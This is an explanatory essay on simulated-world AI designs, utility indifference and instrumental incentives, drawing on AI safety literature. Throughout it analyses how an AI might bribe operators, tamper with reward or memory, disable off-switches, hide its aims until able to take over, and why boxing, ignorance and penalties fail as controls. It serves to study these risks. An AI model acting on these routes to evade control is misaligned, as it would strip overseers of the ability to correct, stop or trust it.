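# Utility indifference and why an agent with goals in a simulation may still seek control of the real world

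## What is an AI whose goal lies inside a simulation?

A simulated-world design is an AI system whose goal concerns only events in a simulated world, such as a computer model of a protein, an epidemic or a game. AI safety researchers have discussed such designs since the early 2010s as a way to get useful work from a very capable system without giving it goals about the real world. But every simulation runs on a physical computer, so the system may be able to get a better result inside the simulation by controlling that computer and the people who run it. One suggested remedy is utility indifference, a way of correcting an agent's values so that it gains nothing by changing the probability of a chosen event.

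### Expected utility

An agent, in this literature, is any system that selects actions for the sake of a goal. The machinery inside can be anything. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference lecture, put neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms on the same footing. The goal takes the form of a utility function, written u, which is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number. Since an agent seldom controls the outcome completely, it multiplies each number by the probability of that outcome given a certain action, and adds up the results:

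EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · u(o)

Here a is the action, and the sum, taken over all possible outcomes o, is that action's expected utility. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility.

A chess program has one match to play, and its utility function gives 1 to a win and 0 to everything else. It can start at once, with a 0.6 probability of winning, or first copy a library of opening moves from an old disk. The disk has a 0.1 probability of jamming, which would make the program forfeit the match. If the copying succeeds, the program's probability of winning rises to 0.8. Starting at once has an expected utility of 0.6, while copying the library has an expected utility of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.72, so the program copies the library.

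Part of the reason to expect an advanced AI to maximise expected utility is a theorem from economics. An agent whose choices do not fit any utility function and consistent set of probabilities can be exploited, losing resources and getting nothing it values in return. Omohundro gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore drives round in circles. He expected self-improving AI systems to find and remove such flaws in themselves, even if their designers had encoded the goals only implicitly. The theorem does not prove this prediction. Expected-utility maximisation is best treated as an idealisation that real systems may approximate to varying degrees.

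### Instrumental incentives

The chess program's utility function gives no value to opening libraries. The program copies one only because doing so makes a win more likely. This kind of reason is called an instrumental incentive. The program can have the same kind of incentive to avoid being switched off. Suppose an operator will switch it off before the match with probability 0.3. If the program leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is 0.7 × 0.72 = 0.504. If it can disable the switch without reducing its chance of winning, its expected utility is 0.72. The program therefore prefers to stay on because it values winning, even though nobody gave it that preference.

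Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show several such tendencies unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. The chess robot in his lecture resists being turned off, breaks into other machines to copy itself, and takes resources regardless of who gets hurt. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) remarked that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the argument about the off-switch, while very smart people kept disputing it loudly.

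Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, put the idea more carefully. He distinguished final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental ones. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain instrumental goals make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Two examples are staying in existence and keeping one's final goals unchanged. The second helps because an agent is more likely to work for a goal in the future if it still has that goal. Bostrom avoided Omohundro's word "drive", which suggests an inner urge like hunger. People have good instrumental reasons to file their tax returns, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do so.

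The incentives arise even when the final goal is very abstract. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI whose only purpose is to compute the digits of pi may destroy humanity to remove threats and gain computing power.

The instrumental convergence thesis covers "a wide range" of goals, not all of them, and philosophers still debate how much it establishes. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* examines it using decision theory. A simulated-world design is an attempt to build an exception to the thesis. It relies on a companion claim of Bostrom's, the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. If an extremely intelligent agent could care only about the number of grains of sand on one island, it could presumably also care only about the states of one simulation. However, the orthogonality thesis concerns what is logically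 possible, and Bostrom said explicitly that it does not make any particular goal easy to install.

### Acting, knowing and valuing

An agent's utility function is defined over the facts that would change the number it returns. These can differ from the facts the agent can affect and the facts it has information about, though the three are easily confused. For example, Omohundro's chess robot contains a register that counts the games it has won. If the utility function is the number in that register, the robot's best plan is to write a huge number there and ignore chess. If the utility function counts games won in the world, tampering with the register achieves nothing. Two robots with these different utility functions would behave quite differently even if their bodies and knowledge were identical.

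Three imaginary systems show how the combinations vary:

| System | What it can affect | What it has information about | What its utility function is defined over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot | The warehouse | The warehouse | Parcels in the real world |
| Boxed question-answerer | Text on one screen | Whatever its operators supply | Possibly still the real world |
| Simulated-world design | The simulation, if all goes as intended | The simulation, and perhaps the real world too | States of the simulation only |

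Boxing means restricting what an AI can physically or electronically affect and, in practice, usually what reaches the AI as well. In *Thinking inside the box*, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined one such system, an "oracle" that does nothing in the world except answer questions. They found that even this narrow arrangement presents considerable challenges. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) listed the engineering requirements for a container used to test an AI, which include closing unintended channels of communication, protecting the log files and restoring the hardware afterwards. They judged no existing mechanism sufficient on its own and recommended using several in layers. They also noted that the tests that would show whether an AI is safe to test may themselves be unsafe.

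A simulation can be used to confine an AI. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers considered a plan in which designers would create an AI in a virtual world, watch how it behaved, and then decide whether to give it access to ours. Hibbard reports in *Decision Support for Safe AI Design* that Chalmers concluded information will inevitably flow in both directions between the two worlds. It flows out because a simulation is useless unless someone observes it, and what the observers see will influence what they do. It flows in because people built the simulated world, and a capable system could draw inferences about them from its design. If the system has also read human texts, it can infer much more. The observers can also release the system, so one with a good model of human psychology might find behaviour that leads them to do so. Chalmers still favoured virtual worlds for early systems,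 as safer than giving them bodies, but he had almost no hope of confining a superintelligence this way.

That pessimism applies only if the superintelligence is trying to get out. Boxing does not change whether it tries, but a simulated-world design is meant to, by defining the agent's utility function over the simulation instead of the real world. Designers could also put such an agent in a box.

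Running an agent in a simulation does not by itself confine its goal to the simulation. Hibbard described an agent that acts only in a simulated world but whose utility function covers the real one. The model that generates the simulation may well include the fact that humans have built a system for studying simulated agents. The agent could then work out that it is in such a system and choose its actions to influence the people who will watch the recording. Hibbard therefore wanted the utility function to refer to the simulated environment.

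### What the designs were for

Simulated-world designs were one of many ideas for making AI safe. Armstrong's slides for a talk, *AI safety*, list "virtual world values" alongside boxed oracles, low-impact AI and tool AI. Their proponents had two different uses in mind for simulated-world designs.

Hibbard wanted designers to test a utility function before anyone built a real agent with it, because a function that looks harmless on paper may have consequences they never foresaw. His 2012 scheme starts with a learning program that observes people and physical objects for a set period. The program looks for the model that best explains its record of observations and actions, favouring shorter models. Formally, it picks the model q that maximises P(h | q) · 4<sup>−|q|</sup>, where h is the record and |q| is the length of the model in bits. The program takes no actions while it observes. Instead,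 many separate AI surrogates, safe and of roughly human ability, talk with people so that the record shows how the world responds to actions.

Next, the designers put a proposed agent into the learned model, where it deals with simulated people and objects up to a fixed end date. Each simulation involves chance, so they run many to sample possible futures. They look at the results only after every simulation has ended, using an interactive map like those meteorologists use to compare weather forecasts. They can also calculate figures such as the health and wealth of the simulated population. The simulations would show the future that the agent, given its model, expects to serve its utility function best, which is what a designer needs to know about a utility function. Hibbard did not claim that these futures would be accurate predictions.

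Armstrong wanted this kind of AI to produce usable answers. Researchers would give the AI a library of candidate drugs and a detailed model of one site on a protein, and the AI would look for candidates that bind to the site. Candidates that bind in the model might not bind in a test tube, but chemists could try the top thousand, and they would probably either find one that works or discover that their model of molecular interaction is badly wrong. Researchers could approach an epidemic in a similar way, using a model of cells joined by explicit rules to a model of people infecting one another. People would study the AI's solution and copy what was useful. *AIs in virtual worlds* describes a version in which the agent also has a reason to shut itself down as soon as it detects that the outside world is affecting the virtual one.

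Copying an answer from the simulation into the real world can also be dangerous, as an example from Armstrong shows. Researchers ask the AI to cure influenza in a detailed model of human biology. It designs a virus that rewrites people's DNA and leaves them almost immune. Tests confirm the immunity, and the researchers release the virus, which ends influenza by killing everyone a few years later. The AI never aimed at anything in the real world. It solved the problem as posed, and people copied a solution that they only partly understood. Armstrong advised keeping the virtual world very different from the real one, since a simpler and more distant model leaves less room for such surprises. However, a distant model will also tend to yield fewer answers worth copying.

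People can at least work on the problem of dangerous answers by checking them before copying them. They could hardly take their time over this if the agent were also working against them. A simulated-world design is appealing because an agent that values nothing in our world should have no reason to interfere with it. The warehouse robot may shove a person aside because its parcels are in the same building as the person, but an agent whose utility function is defined over simulated molecules gets no utility from money, territory or its own freedom.

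Hibbard warned against the natural tendency to imagine oneself in the agent's place. A human trapped in a simulation would be motivated to act in the real world, but an agent with a utility function u′ defined over the simulation would not be, "except as a means to increase u' in the simulation." This exception is important because the simulated world depends at every step on a machine in the real world.

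## Why would it want control of the real world?

Imagine an AI that designs bridges inside a simulation. Its utility function u gives each state of the simulated world a number between 0 and 1, which depends on how much simulated traffic the bridge can carry and how much simulated steel it needs. The AI places no value on real bridges or real people. It may still have a reason to influence real people, and the argument for this has five premises:

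1. A physical computation, the run, produces the simulated states that u measures.
2. Events in the real world can change the run.
3. The agent can find this out.
4. The agent has some output that affects people or machines outside the simulation.
5. Some real-world effect within the agent's reach would raise its expected u above what it can get by simply designing bridges.

If all five are true, an agent that maximises expected utility will act on the real world. Its incentive is instrumental, like the chess program's incentive to disable its off-switch, so it doesn't need to enjoy power or resent its operators.

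Premise 5 needs separate support because premises 1 to 4 could be true of an agent that has nothing to gain from controlling the real world. For example, the AI affects a real engineer who reads its designs, but the engineer's opinion may make no difference to the simulated bridge. The argument also assumes that the system compares its options by expected u. A system that only approximates this might never consider acting on the real world.

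### Which premise each safeguard denies

A simulated-world design tries to put the agent in the position of Alexei, a video game player described in *Embedded Agency* (2019). Alexei stands outside his game, so he can treat himself as an unchanging, indivisible atom and only has to think about the game. The paper contrasts him with Emmy, who is playing real life and is part of the world she acts on. But the AI's simulation runs on a machine in our world, just as Alexei's game runs on a machine in his room, and this is all that premise 1 requires. The main way to deny premise 1 is to say that the agent could value an abstract mathematical world, of which the run is only a copy.

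Engineers can weaken premise 2 by protecting the run from outside interference, meaning any real-world event that makes it depart from the simulation's own rules. For example, they could compute every step on several machines and halt if the results disagree. A hardware fault would then be very unlikely to get through. This gives little protection against people who have permission to change all the machines at once, which the operators of a research tool usually need to fix bugs and load new problems.

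Another approach is to keep the agent ignorant of the real world, which would make premise 3 false. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) gives some reason to think this is possible, because an AI perceives its environment only through a stream of bits, and designers can in principle make that stream identical whether it comes from a simulation or from reality. *What if we make it think it’s in a simulation?* argues that this would be much harder in practice. Reality is detailed enough to contain a plausible explanation of how the AI came to exist, and it holds far more computing resources than the AI needs to run. Most games and simulated environments are smaller than the AI. An AI that designs bridges in a simulated world of girders and traffic might well notice that such a world could never have produced it.

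Operators also reveal themselves when they intervene. *Law without law* (2017), a paper on physics and information theory, distinguishes a closed simulation, which no outside information enters, from an open one, in which programmers might regularly step in. In a closed simulation, the best compressed description of events is eventually the simulation's own algorithm. In an open one, the best description eventually includes part of the external world, because patterns from outside enter the simulation. This result concerns an idealised observer in the very long run. Still, it suggests a difficulty with any agent that looks for the shortest good explanation of its record, as Hibbard's learning program does, because the agent gets more evidence that the operators exist each time they adjust the simulation.

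Boxing is meant to make premise 4 false. It can narrow the channel between the agent and the world, but people still have to see the results at some point, so in one version they wait until the run is over to look.

The remaining premise, premise 5, concerns payoffs. Operators can threaten the agent with a bad score if they catch it interfering, so that trying is not worth the risk. Utility indifference instead changes the agent's values, and is meant to ensure that the agent would gain nothing even if it interfered successfully.

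### What the agent could gain

The most direct gain from controlling the real world is a better simulated world, or a higher score for the same world. Researchers have mostly written about the score. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of an agent that plays a board game and tampers with the sensor that counts its points. Once an agent finds such an easy source of reward, it won't be inclined to stop using it.

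*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) examines this incentive in agents trained by reinforcement learning. A program converts information about the state of the world into a number, the reward, which the agent learns to maximise. The agent may therefore have an incentive to change the program's source code or output. In one hypothetical case, an agent is supposed to learn whether its task is to gather rocks or diamonds. It finds that it can get more reward by changing its reward function and preventing anyone from correcting it. People can easily see how such tricks would increase the reward, and there is no principled reason an advanced learning system couldn't see it too.

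The incentive can arise even if the designers meant the reward only as a message. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an idealised agent that has to infer its goal from what it observes. Suppose its designers send a large reward whenever they are satisfied with the world. The agent may conclude that they were satisfied by the state of the world, or by the reward being sent. No observation can refute the second conclusion, and it gives the agent a reason to take control of the reward.

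A simulated-world design gives less protection against this problem than it seems to, even though u measures simulated states and ignores the number on the scoreboard. Hibbard had earlier shown by examples that agents can avoid deluding themselves if their utility functions refer to their models of the environment. This helps more for a robot in the real world, like Omohundro's chess player, than in a simulation, where the state of the world is itself a set of numbers in a computer's memory. Anyone who can write to that memory can add a flawless bridge, which will be as much a part of the simulated world as one the AI designed. The agent would gain from the edit unless u counted only states that the simulation's own rules had produced.

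The AI can also gain by preventing people from stopping or altering the run. Suppose the engineers plan to stop as soon as the bridge scores 0.60, although the AI could reach 0.70 with another day's work. Or suppose they plan to correct the simulated physics in a way that makes good bridges harder to build. In both cases the AI would get a higher u if the engineers didn't carry out their plan. It has more to gain if u adds up over time, since every further hour with a good bridge increases the total.

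*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that the mere possibility of one day tampering with its own reward gives an AI a strong reason to preserve itself now. An AI that wanted to tamper would expect people to shut it down if they found out, so it would have to wait until it had a workable plan for taking over, hide its intentions in the meantime, and acquire enough power to carry the plan out. The argument applies to agents that plan far ahead, since one that cared only about the next hour would have no reason to wait.

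The bridge AI might also gain computing power from controlling the real world. With a faster computer, it could test more designs and find a better one. The simulation could still follow its own rules perfectly, so checking several copies of the run against each other would not remove this incentive.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model of an agent that takes resources from places it doesn't care about. They divided a universe into regions, each with its own state. At every step the agent chooses an action in each region, and some actions produce resources that it can spend in other regions. Its utility is the sum of the utilities of the regions' final states:

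U = u₁(s₁) + u₂(s₂) + … + uₙ(sₙ)

The agent is indifferent to region i if uᵢ has the same value for every state of that region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that every optimal strategy still extracts resources from region i if the extraction returns at least the resources it uses and lets the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without the region's resources. The same holds if the agent cares slightly about the region, as long as the improvement elsewhere is greater than anything it could lose in the region.

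They illustrated this with a toy model called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of m symbols, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. It can burn a 0 or a 1 to get one unit of energy, which permanently turns the symbol into an X. It can also spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. If the agent is indifferent to one region and the others start with at least m zeros in total, every optimal strategy burns all the symbols in that region, or all but one.

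A simulated-world agent is indifferent in this sense to everything outside the simulation, so its indifference to us gives it no reason to leave us alone. Some people have objected that a powerful agent wouldn't bother with our resources because there are so many elsewhere in the universe. Benson-Tilsen and Soares replied that the agent could take both. The objection works only if the agent would lose more than it gained by taking the Earth's resources, and sunlight alone delivers around 10 million joules a day to each square metre of land.

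The theorems apply to a very idealised agent. It stands outside the universe it acts on, the regions affect one another only through its pool of resources, and it always finds the best strategy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model doesn't show when an agent of limited ability would start behaving this way, and Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, questions how much such theorems establish. The AI may also have little to gain from controlling the real world. If the bridge simulation is small enough for the AI to search almost completely on one computer, a second computer will hardly improve its score.

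An agent might have only some of these incentives. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) argues, for example, that an incentive to control the reward channel can't be reduced to a desire for more physical resources. If the engineers gave the bridge AI every computer it could use, it would need no more computing power but would have just as much reason to have somebody edit the bridge.

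### Hibbard's bribe

If the agent can persuade a person to write to the computer's memory, it doesn't need to do so itself. In the 2012 paper that proposed testing agents in simulated worlds, Hibbard asked whether such an agent would act in the real world and answered with a story about bribery.

Like an agent whose utility function covers the real world, this one may infer from its model that people are testing it in a simulation. It can then predict how its human users will respond to what they see, and may calculate that a bribe would work. It would offer to act for the users in the real world if they manipulate its simulated environment to increase u′, its utility function over that environment. The users would also have to give it some means of acting in the real world so that it could keep its side of the bargain. The agent's actions would insert the offer into the simulated history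 in spoken or written language, and the users would find it when they view that history.

The agent can do this without any flaw in the hardware or software. It uses only the display, which the users need to learn anything from the simulation. It places no value on the work it offers to do for them and would do it only to raise u′, which is the exception Hibbard allowed. He proposed cutting off the agent's utility at a fixed time and hiding the results until then, but he did not claim that this fully solved the problem.

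Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, retold the story to cover agents that pursue a logical goal by proving statements, as well as agents that maximise utility. He still wanted users to wait until the simulation had finished before looking at it, but he left out the cut-off in utility and the admission that the problem might remain open.

The earlier paper already described the users as the greatest risk, because they might be tempted to modify the system so that it acted for them in the real world. The book adds that they could be tempted even without a bribe, since they are intelligent people and will know that the agent could serve their private purposes if they released it. Hibbard wanted the people who develop and test AI to make awareness of this danger a prominent part of their culture, and he recommended publishing test results. These measures would help against a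 corrupt tester, but would do less about an honest one whom the agent had persuaded that altering the simulation was a good idea.

The book also extends Hibbard's warning against imagining oneself in the agent's place. He argued that an agent whose motives concern the simulation has no more reason to escape into our world than we have to escape into a simulated one. He concluded that it would not behave well in tests just to get people to release it.

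This comparison is convincing about the agent's final goals, but it doesn't show that the agent would leave our world alone. People don't want to live inside a bank's computer, but they care about the numbers stored there because those numbers determine what they can buy, and a few people break in to change them. The real world would matter to the bridge AI in much the same way. If being released would help it get a better simulated bridge, it would have a reason to behave well in tests until it was released.

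### When an attempt is worth making

Whether the bridge AI should try something like this depends on the odds and the payoffs. Suppose that it can score 0.60 by ordinary designing. An attempt at outside interference costs it 0.02, because it has to spend time on the attempt that it could have spent on the bridge. The attempt succeeds with probability 0.3, in which case someone edits the simulation and the final score is 1.00. If the attempt fails, the AI goes back to work and finishes with 0.58. The expected utility of trying is:

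0.3 × 1.00 + 0.7 × 0.58 = 0.706

This is more than 0.60, so the AI tries. It would do so at much worse odds as well. Let b be the score from ordinary designing, s the score after a successful attempt and f the score after a failed one. An attempt with probability p of success is worth making when p · s + (1 − p) · f is greater than b, or equivalently when:

p > (b − f) / (s − f)

With these numbers the threshold is 0.02 / 0.42, or about 4.8%.

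Because this threshold is so low, keeping the AI partly ignorant of the outside world is a weak safeguard. If the AI thinks there is only an even chance that an outside world with people in it exists, its probability of success falls to 0.15, but the attempt is still worth 0.643. To prevent the attempt this way, the designers would have to make the AI more than about 84% sure that there was nobody outside to persuade.

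Operators can deter the AI by penalizing failed attempts. If every failed attempt ends the run with a score of zero, f is 0 and the threshold rises to 60%. An attempt with a 0.3 probability of success is then worth only 0.30, so the AI does better to keep designing bridges, though it would still prefer that somebody edit the simulation.

A more capable AI is likely to have a better chance of success. Once that chance reaches 70%, an attempt is worth 0.70 even if failure scores zero, so the AI makes it. The operators could impose a heavier penalty by letting u fall below zero. If a failed attempt scored −9, the threshold for making an attempt would be a 96% chance of success. But as long as success is worth more than ordinary designing, no finite penalty can raise the threshold to 100%, so a sufficiently reliable attempt is always worth making.

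Greater capability can also reduce the AI's incentive to interfere, since a better designer gets a higher score without interfering. If the AI could reach 0.90 honestly, the threat of a zero would deter any attempt with less than a 90% chance of success. If it could reach 1.00, it would have nothing to gain by interfering. However, the simulated physics may not allow a perfect bridge. The AI's honest score would then stop rising somewhere below 1.00, while its chance of interfering successfully might continue to rise.

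The threat also gives the AI a new reason to interfere in the real world, because the people who would carry it out are there. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) begins with an operator who sits in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. The threat only means that the AI must take control of the explosives, the detonator or the operator before it misbehaves, which for an extremely intelligent system would be "merely a slight extra difficulty".

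Others have hoped that capable systems would cooperate with people because cooperation and trade are useful for almost any goal. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent trades only as long as trading brings in more than it could get by force or other means. They thought it reasonable to expect cooperation from a machine that was not much more powerful than all of humanity. The bribe in Hibbard's story is a trade of this kind. An agent that could alter the simulation without the users' help would have no reason to offer them anything.

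An AI that is too weak to succeed today may wait, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* predicts. Good behaviour under a threat is therefore poor evidence about what the AI will do later. For example, if interference has a 0.3 chance of success and failure scores zero, an AI that would gain from successful interference and an AI that would gain nothing from it will both design bridges instead.

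## Could the agent simply not care about the computer it runs on?

The main argument starts from the premise that a physical computation produces the states the agent values. Defenders of simulated-world designs can reject this premise by giving the agent a goal about mathematical facts. The number 17 would still be prime if every computer on Earth broke down. Similarly, the rules and starting state of the bridge simulation determine every later step, even if nobody ever runs the simulation. If the agent values those mathematical facts, and the machine only displays them to us, the agent gains nothing by changing what the machine displays.

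### Valuing the mathematics and not the machine

A simulation's recorded state is the set of numbers in a particular computer's memory. Its abstract state is what the simulation's rules imply, given where it started. The two agree as long as the machine works properly, but outside interference can make them differ. Suppose an engineer overwrites the memory to turn a mediocre simulated bridge into a perfect one. The recorded score rises from 0.60 to 1.00, but the abstract score stays at 0.60 because the rules never produced the perfect bridge.

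The attempt at interference is worth 0.706 to an AI that values the recorded score, but only 0.58 to one that values the abstract score. The second AI does better to keep designing, because the attempt takes time and gains it nothing, even if it succeeds. The operators don't need to threaten it with a penalty. Hibbard's bribe also fails, because the users can't offer to change a mathematical fact.

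However, the AI might still want a faster computer for its own thinking, which would not change the abstract world. To remove this incentive, designers would need an AI that wanted only the result it would reach by running unmodified on its original hardware. Critics of the abstract-world reply doubt that anyone could build such an AI.

Defenders answer by moving the AI into the mathematics as well. They imagine a small abstract world, with physics much like ours, in which an AI runs on an idealised computer and tries to arrange the rest of that world. Humans calculate what happens there and copy whatever looks useful. The AI could try to manipulate these humans into running a similar AI on a faster machine. If it succeeded, they would see a different history, but the original abstract world would not change, because it contains no humans to manipulate and no extra hardware to take. An AI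 that judged plans by their effects in that world would reject this one as a waste of computing time, and an accurate simulation of the AI would do the same.

One critic found this fatalistic and hard to reconcile with an agent that has preferences. If everything the AI does is already a mathematical fact, it may seem to have nothing left to choose. But this objection applies to any deterministic program, so it doesn't count against this design in particular. A chess program's move follows from its code and the position on the board, and the program still selects that move by comparing it with others.

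*Embedded Agency* uses the five-and-ten problem to illustrate a difficulty in how such an agent should reason about its own choices. An agent that only wants money can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It knows its own source code and looks for proofs about what each choice would bring. It takes the five if it can prove that doing so brings more, and otherwise it takes the ten.

Surprisingly, the agent takes the five if it has enough time to search. Consider the statement "if I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get $0." If the agent proved this, it would take the five. The first half would then be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent wouldn't take the ten, and in logic an if-then statement counts as true when its condition is false. Löb's theorem says that if you can prove that a proof of some statement would make it true, you can prove the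 statement. The agent can therefore find a proof of the statement about the five and the ten.

An AI that reasoned about itself as a piece of mathematics might make similar mistakes. These mistakes could make it bad at designing bridges, but they wouldn't by themselves give it a reason to interfere with our world.

### Why a mathematical goal can still require hardware

The AI's incentive to seek computing power depends on which mathematical fact it values. Suppose u is the abstract score of the design that the AI hands to the engineers. Editing the computer's memory can't improve that design, but more computing power could help the AI find a better one. A 600-digit number has definite prime factors even if nobody has enough computing power to find them, and the best bridge in a simulated world may be just as hard to find.

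Suppose a second computer would let the AI find a bridge that scores 0.70. It has a 0.3 probability of getting the computer, and it finishes with 0.58 if it fails. The attempt is worth:

0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.58 = 0.616

This is still more than 0.60, so the AI tries to get the computer. Trying is worthwhile if the chance of success is above about 17%. The threshold was only 4.8% when success meant a perfect recorded score, so valuing the abstract score weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it.

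Alexei, the video game player in *Embedded Agency*, would have no use for a second computer because he can hold the entire game in his mind. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he knows how each possible game would respond to each button he presses. The paper models players like him with AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Nobody could build AIXI, because no computer can carry out its calculation. It is outside its environment and made of something more powerful than anything in it.

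A real AI is more like Emmy, whose mind is too small to hold an accurate, detailed model of the world around her. Her mind is made of the same kind of parts as everything else, so she can change how it works. An AI that designs bridges may be much larger than its simulated world, but it still can't predict the result of every design. Even if it values only mathematics, it is still a physical program in our world, where it could find more hardware to think with.

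The abstract-world reply is therefore complete only for a very particular goal:

| What u measures | If somebody edits the memory | If the AI gets more computing power |
|---|---|---|
| The score recorded in the machine | u rises | u rises if the AI finds a better design |
| The abstract score of the design the AI hands over | No change | u rises if the AI finds a better design |
| The history of an abstract world that contains the AI and its idealised computer | No change | No change |

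Under the goal in the last row, the AI would gain nothing by finding a better bridge on borrowed hardware. It could still try to build more computers inside the abstract world. This would be harmless to us, since the real machine could take longer to calculate each simulated second, and the delay would be undetectable from inside the simulation.

### Training uses the record

Designers also have to get the AI to value the abstract world, and training gives them little help. A training program can only score what some machine records. If the AI designs a million practice bridges on hardware that works perfectly, the recorded and abstract scores agree every time, so an AI that values the record does exactly as well as one that values the abstract world. The designers would see a difference only when the AI could interfere with the record. If a hardware fault raised a score during training,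 the program would reward whatever the AI had just done, which would favour valuing the record.

This ambiguity is similar to the one Cohen, Hutter and Osborne found in agents that infer their goals from rewards. BoMAI, a boxed design with a time limit, has a related problem with stored rewards. Testing doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because testers can only find out the abstract score by computing it, which produces another record. They can catch errors by repeating the calculation on separate machines, but they still can't learn whether the AI values the abstract score or the record.

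If the designers can write u directly into the AI, they avoid the problem of training, but they still have to specify which abstract world they mean. Engineers would want to revise the simulation as they learned from it. For example, they might build one of the AI's bridges, find that it performs worse than predicted, and correct the simulated physics. Defining u over whatever world the computer is running would accommodate these revisions, but the AI could then raise u by persuading the engineers to load a world with weaker gravity. The designers can prevent this by writing the complete rules of one world into u, but they would then have to write a new u for every revision.

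The AI's own methods could also cause trouble, even if its designers define u correctly. An AI that can't work out every consequence of the toy world's rules would probably look for simpler models of that world and test them by running the simulation. It might find a model that describes the toy world together with the real computer. This model is false as a claim about the abstract world, but the tests would support it because they run on the real computer. If the AI tried a plan that exploited a weakness in the hardware, the simulation would change. An AI that treated its test results as facts about the abstract world could then come to pursue such plans.

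One proposed condition for safety is that the toy world should take fewer bits to describe than the toy world and the physical world together. AIXI shows why description length could matter. It gives each possible program q a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>, where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so a program 20 bits longer starts with about a millionth of the weight. But AIXI also discards any program that contradicts its observations, so one visible hardware fault would eliminate the short program containing only the toy world's rules. The agent would then have some reason to consider an outside world, as it would if operators kept adjusting the simulation.

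Designers could instead build in a fixed set of concepts so that the AI never considers hypotheses about computers or people. Some critics think this would make the AI too weak to be useful, because in their view intelligence gets its power from searching through many possible hypotheses. They haven't proved this. A fixed set of concepts is clearly enough for some games, though whether it would be enough for difficult engineering is harder to say.

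Designers also can't assume that a world isolated in theory will be isolated in practice. Quantum cryptography is secure in theory, but early versions sent some bits on several particles instead of one, so an eavesdropper could intercept the extras. An evolutionary algorithm meant to design an oscillator instead produced a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers.

Defenders of abstract worlds draw some encouragement from the radio, because the algorithm tested its circuits in the real world. In a computer model that left out the signals, a radio would have scored no better than any other circuit that failed to oscillate. Defenders also point out that information flowing out of the simulation is harmless if the AI has no incentive to exploit it. They worry more about real-world events changing the simulation, and hope that error correction can make such changes extremely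 rare.

### Would a much stronger Go program want anything else?

AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, seems to support the abstract-world reply. It pursues a win very effectively, but its goals don't concern atoms. One defender of this view argues that this would remain true even if AlphaGo became far better at Go. It plays a single abstract game and doesn't try to accumulate wins or stop people from unplugging it. This view extends the orthogonality thesis to the question of which part of reality an agent's goals concern.

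Conflict can also disappear when two agents care about different things. If you played chess against AlphaZero, a related program that plays at a superhuman level, while secretly trying only to have more pawns after ten moves, you might succeed even though you would lose the game. AlphaZero uses pawns, but it isn't competing to have the most of them at that point.

AlphaGo's safety has another explanation besides its goal being about Go. It can't form the hypothesis that its board is part of a larger universe, so it can't make plans about computers or programmers. A stronger player built the same way would have the same limitation. An AI that understood physics would be less safe, because its safety would depend on its designers keeping it ignorant of our world.

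If the AI knew all about our world and still cared only about Go, its response to programmers giving its opponent extra stones mid-game would depend on what it valued about Go. If it valued the position in the computer's memory, it would have a reason to stop them. If it valued the abstract game under the original rules, it would have no such reason, because the extra stones would belong to a different game. But if it wanted to find the best possible moves, it could still want more hardware.

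A program might also know how to interfere without trying to. Training gives it habits that worked during training, which may not amount to maximising any simple utility function. One suggested experiment would train a game-playing AI on two tasks. In the first, it predicts the result of a move, and a "cheat button" always produces a win. In the second, it chooses moves, but pressing the button has no effect on whether it wins. The AI would learn what the button does without ever gaining from pressing it. It's unclear whether it would press the button if it later had the chance. Training it to choose changes that improve its own play would make such interference more likely.

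These examples show that a sufficiently capable AI with a goal in a simulation won't necessarily seek control of the real world. AlphaGo's planning doesn't involve the real world, and an AI with the goal in the last row of the table would gain nothing by controlling it. The argument still applies to an AI that plans using a model of our world and values either the recorded state or the best answer it can find. Most proposals for using simulated worlds to solve practical problems need an AI that looks for good answers, and extra computing power is likely to help more on harder problems.

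### Agents that consider only legal moves

Designers could also restrict which actions the agent considers. A utility function can depend on an agent's actions as well as on the state of the world, so an agent that maximises one won't necessarily try to acquire as many resources as possible. This answers a common argument that useful AIs will seek resources in this way because they must maximise some utility function to avoid being exploited.

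For example, let A be a trading program that maximises profit. A second program could have this utility function:

- If A would choose a legal trade, U is 1 for making the same trade and 0 for anything else.
- If A would choose an illegal trade, U is 1 for making no trade and 0 for anything else.

The second program maximises its utility consistently, and it has no use for more money as such. This shows that expected-utility maximisation doesn't by itself lead to seizing resources. But the program still has to work out what A would do and whether it would be legal. If those questions were difficult, it might seek more computing power to answer them.

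Training such a program could be harder than training A, because profits and losses arrive every day, while courts may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. Designers could train A first and then train another program to imitate it except when A breaks a rule. This might roughly double the cost, and it wouldn't avoid the danger if A, the unrestricted program, is itself dangerous.

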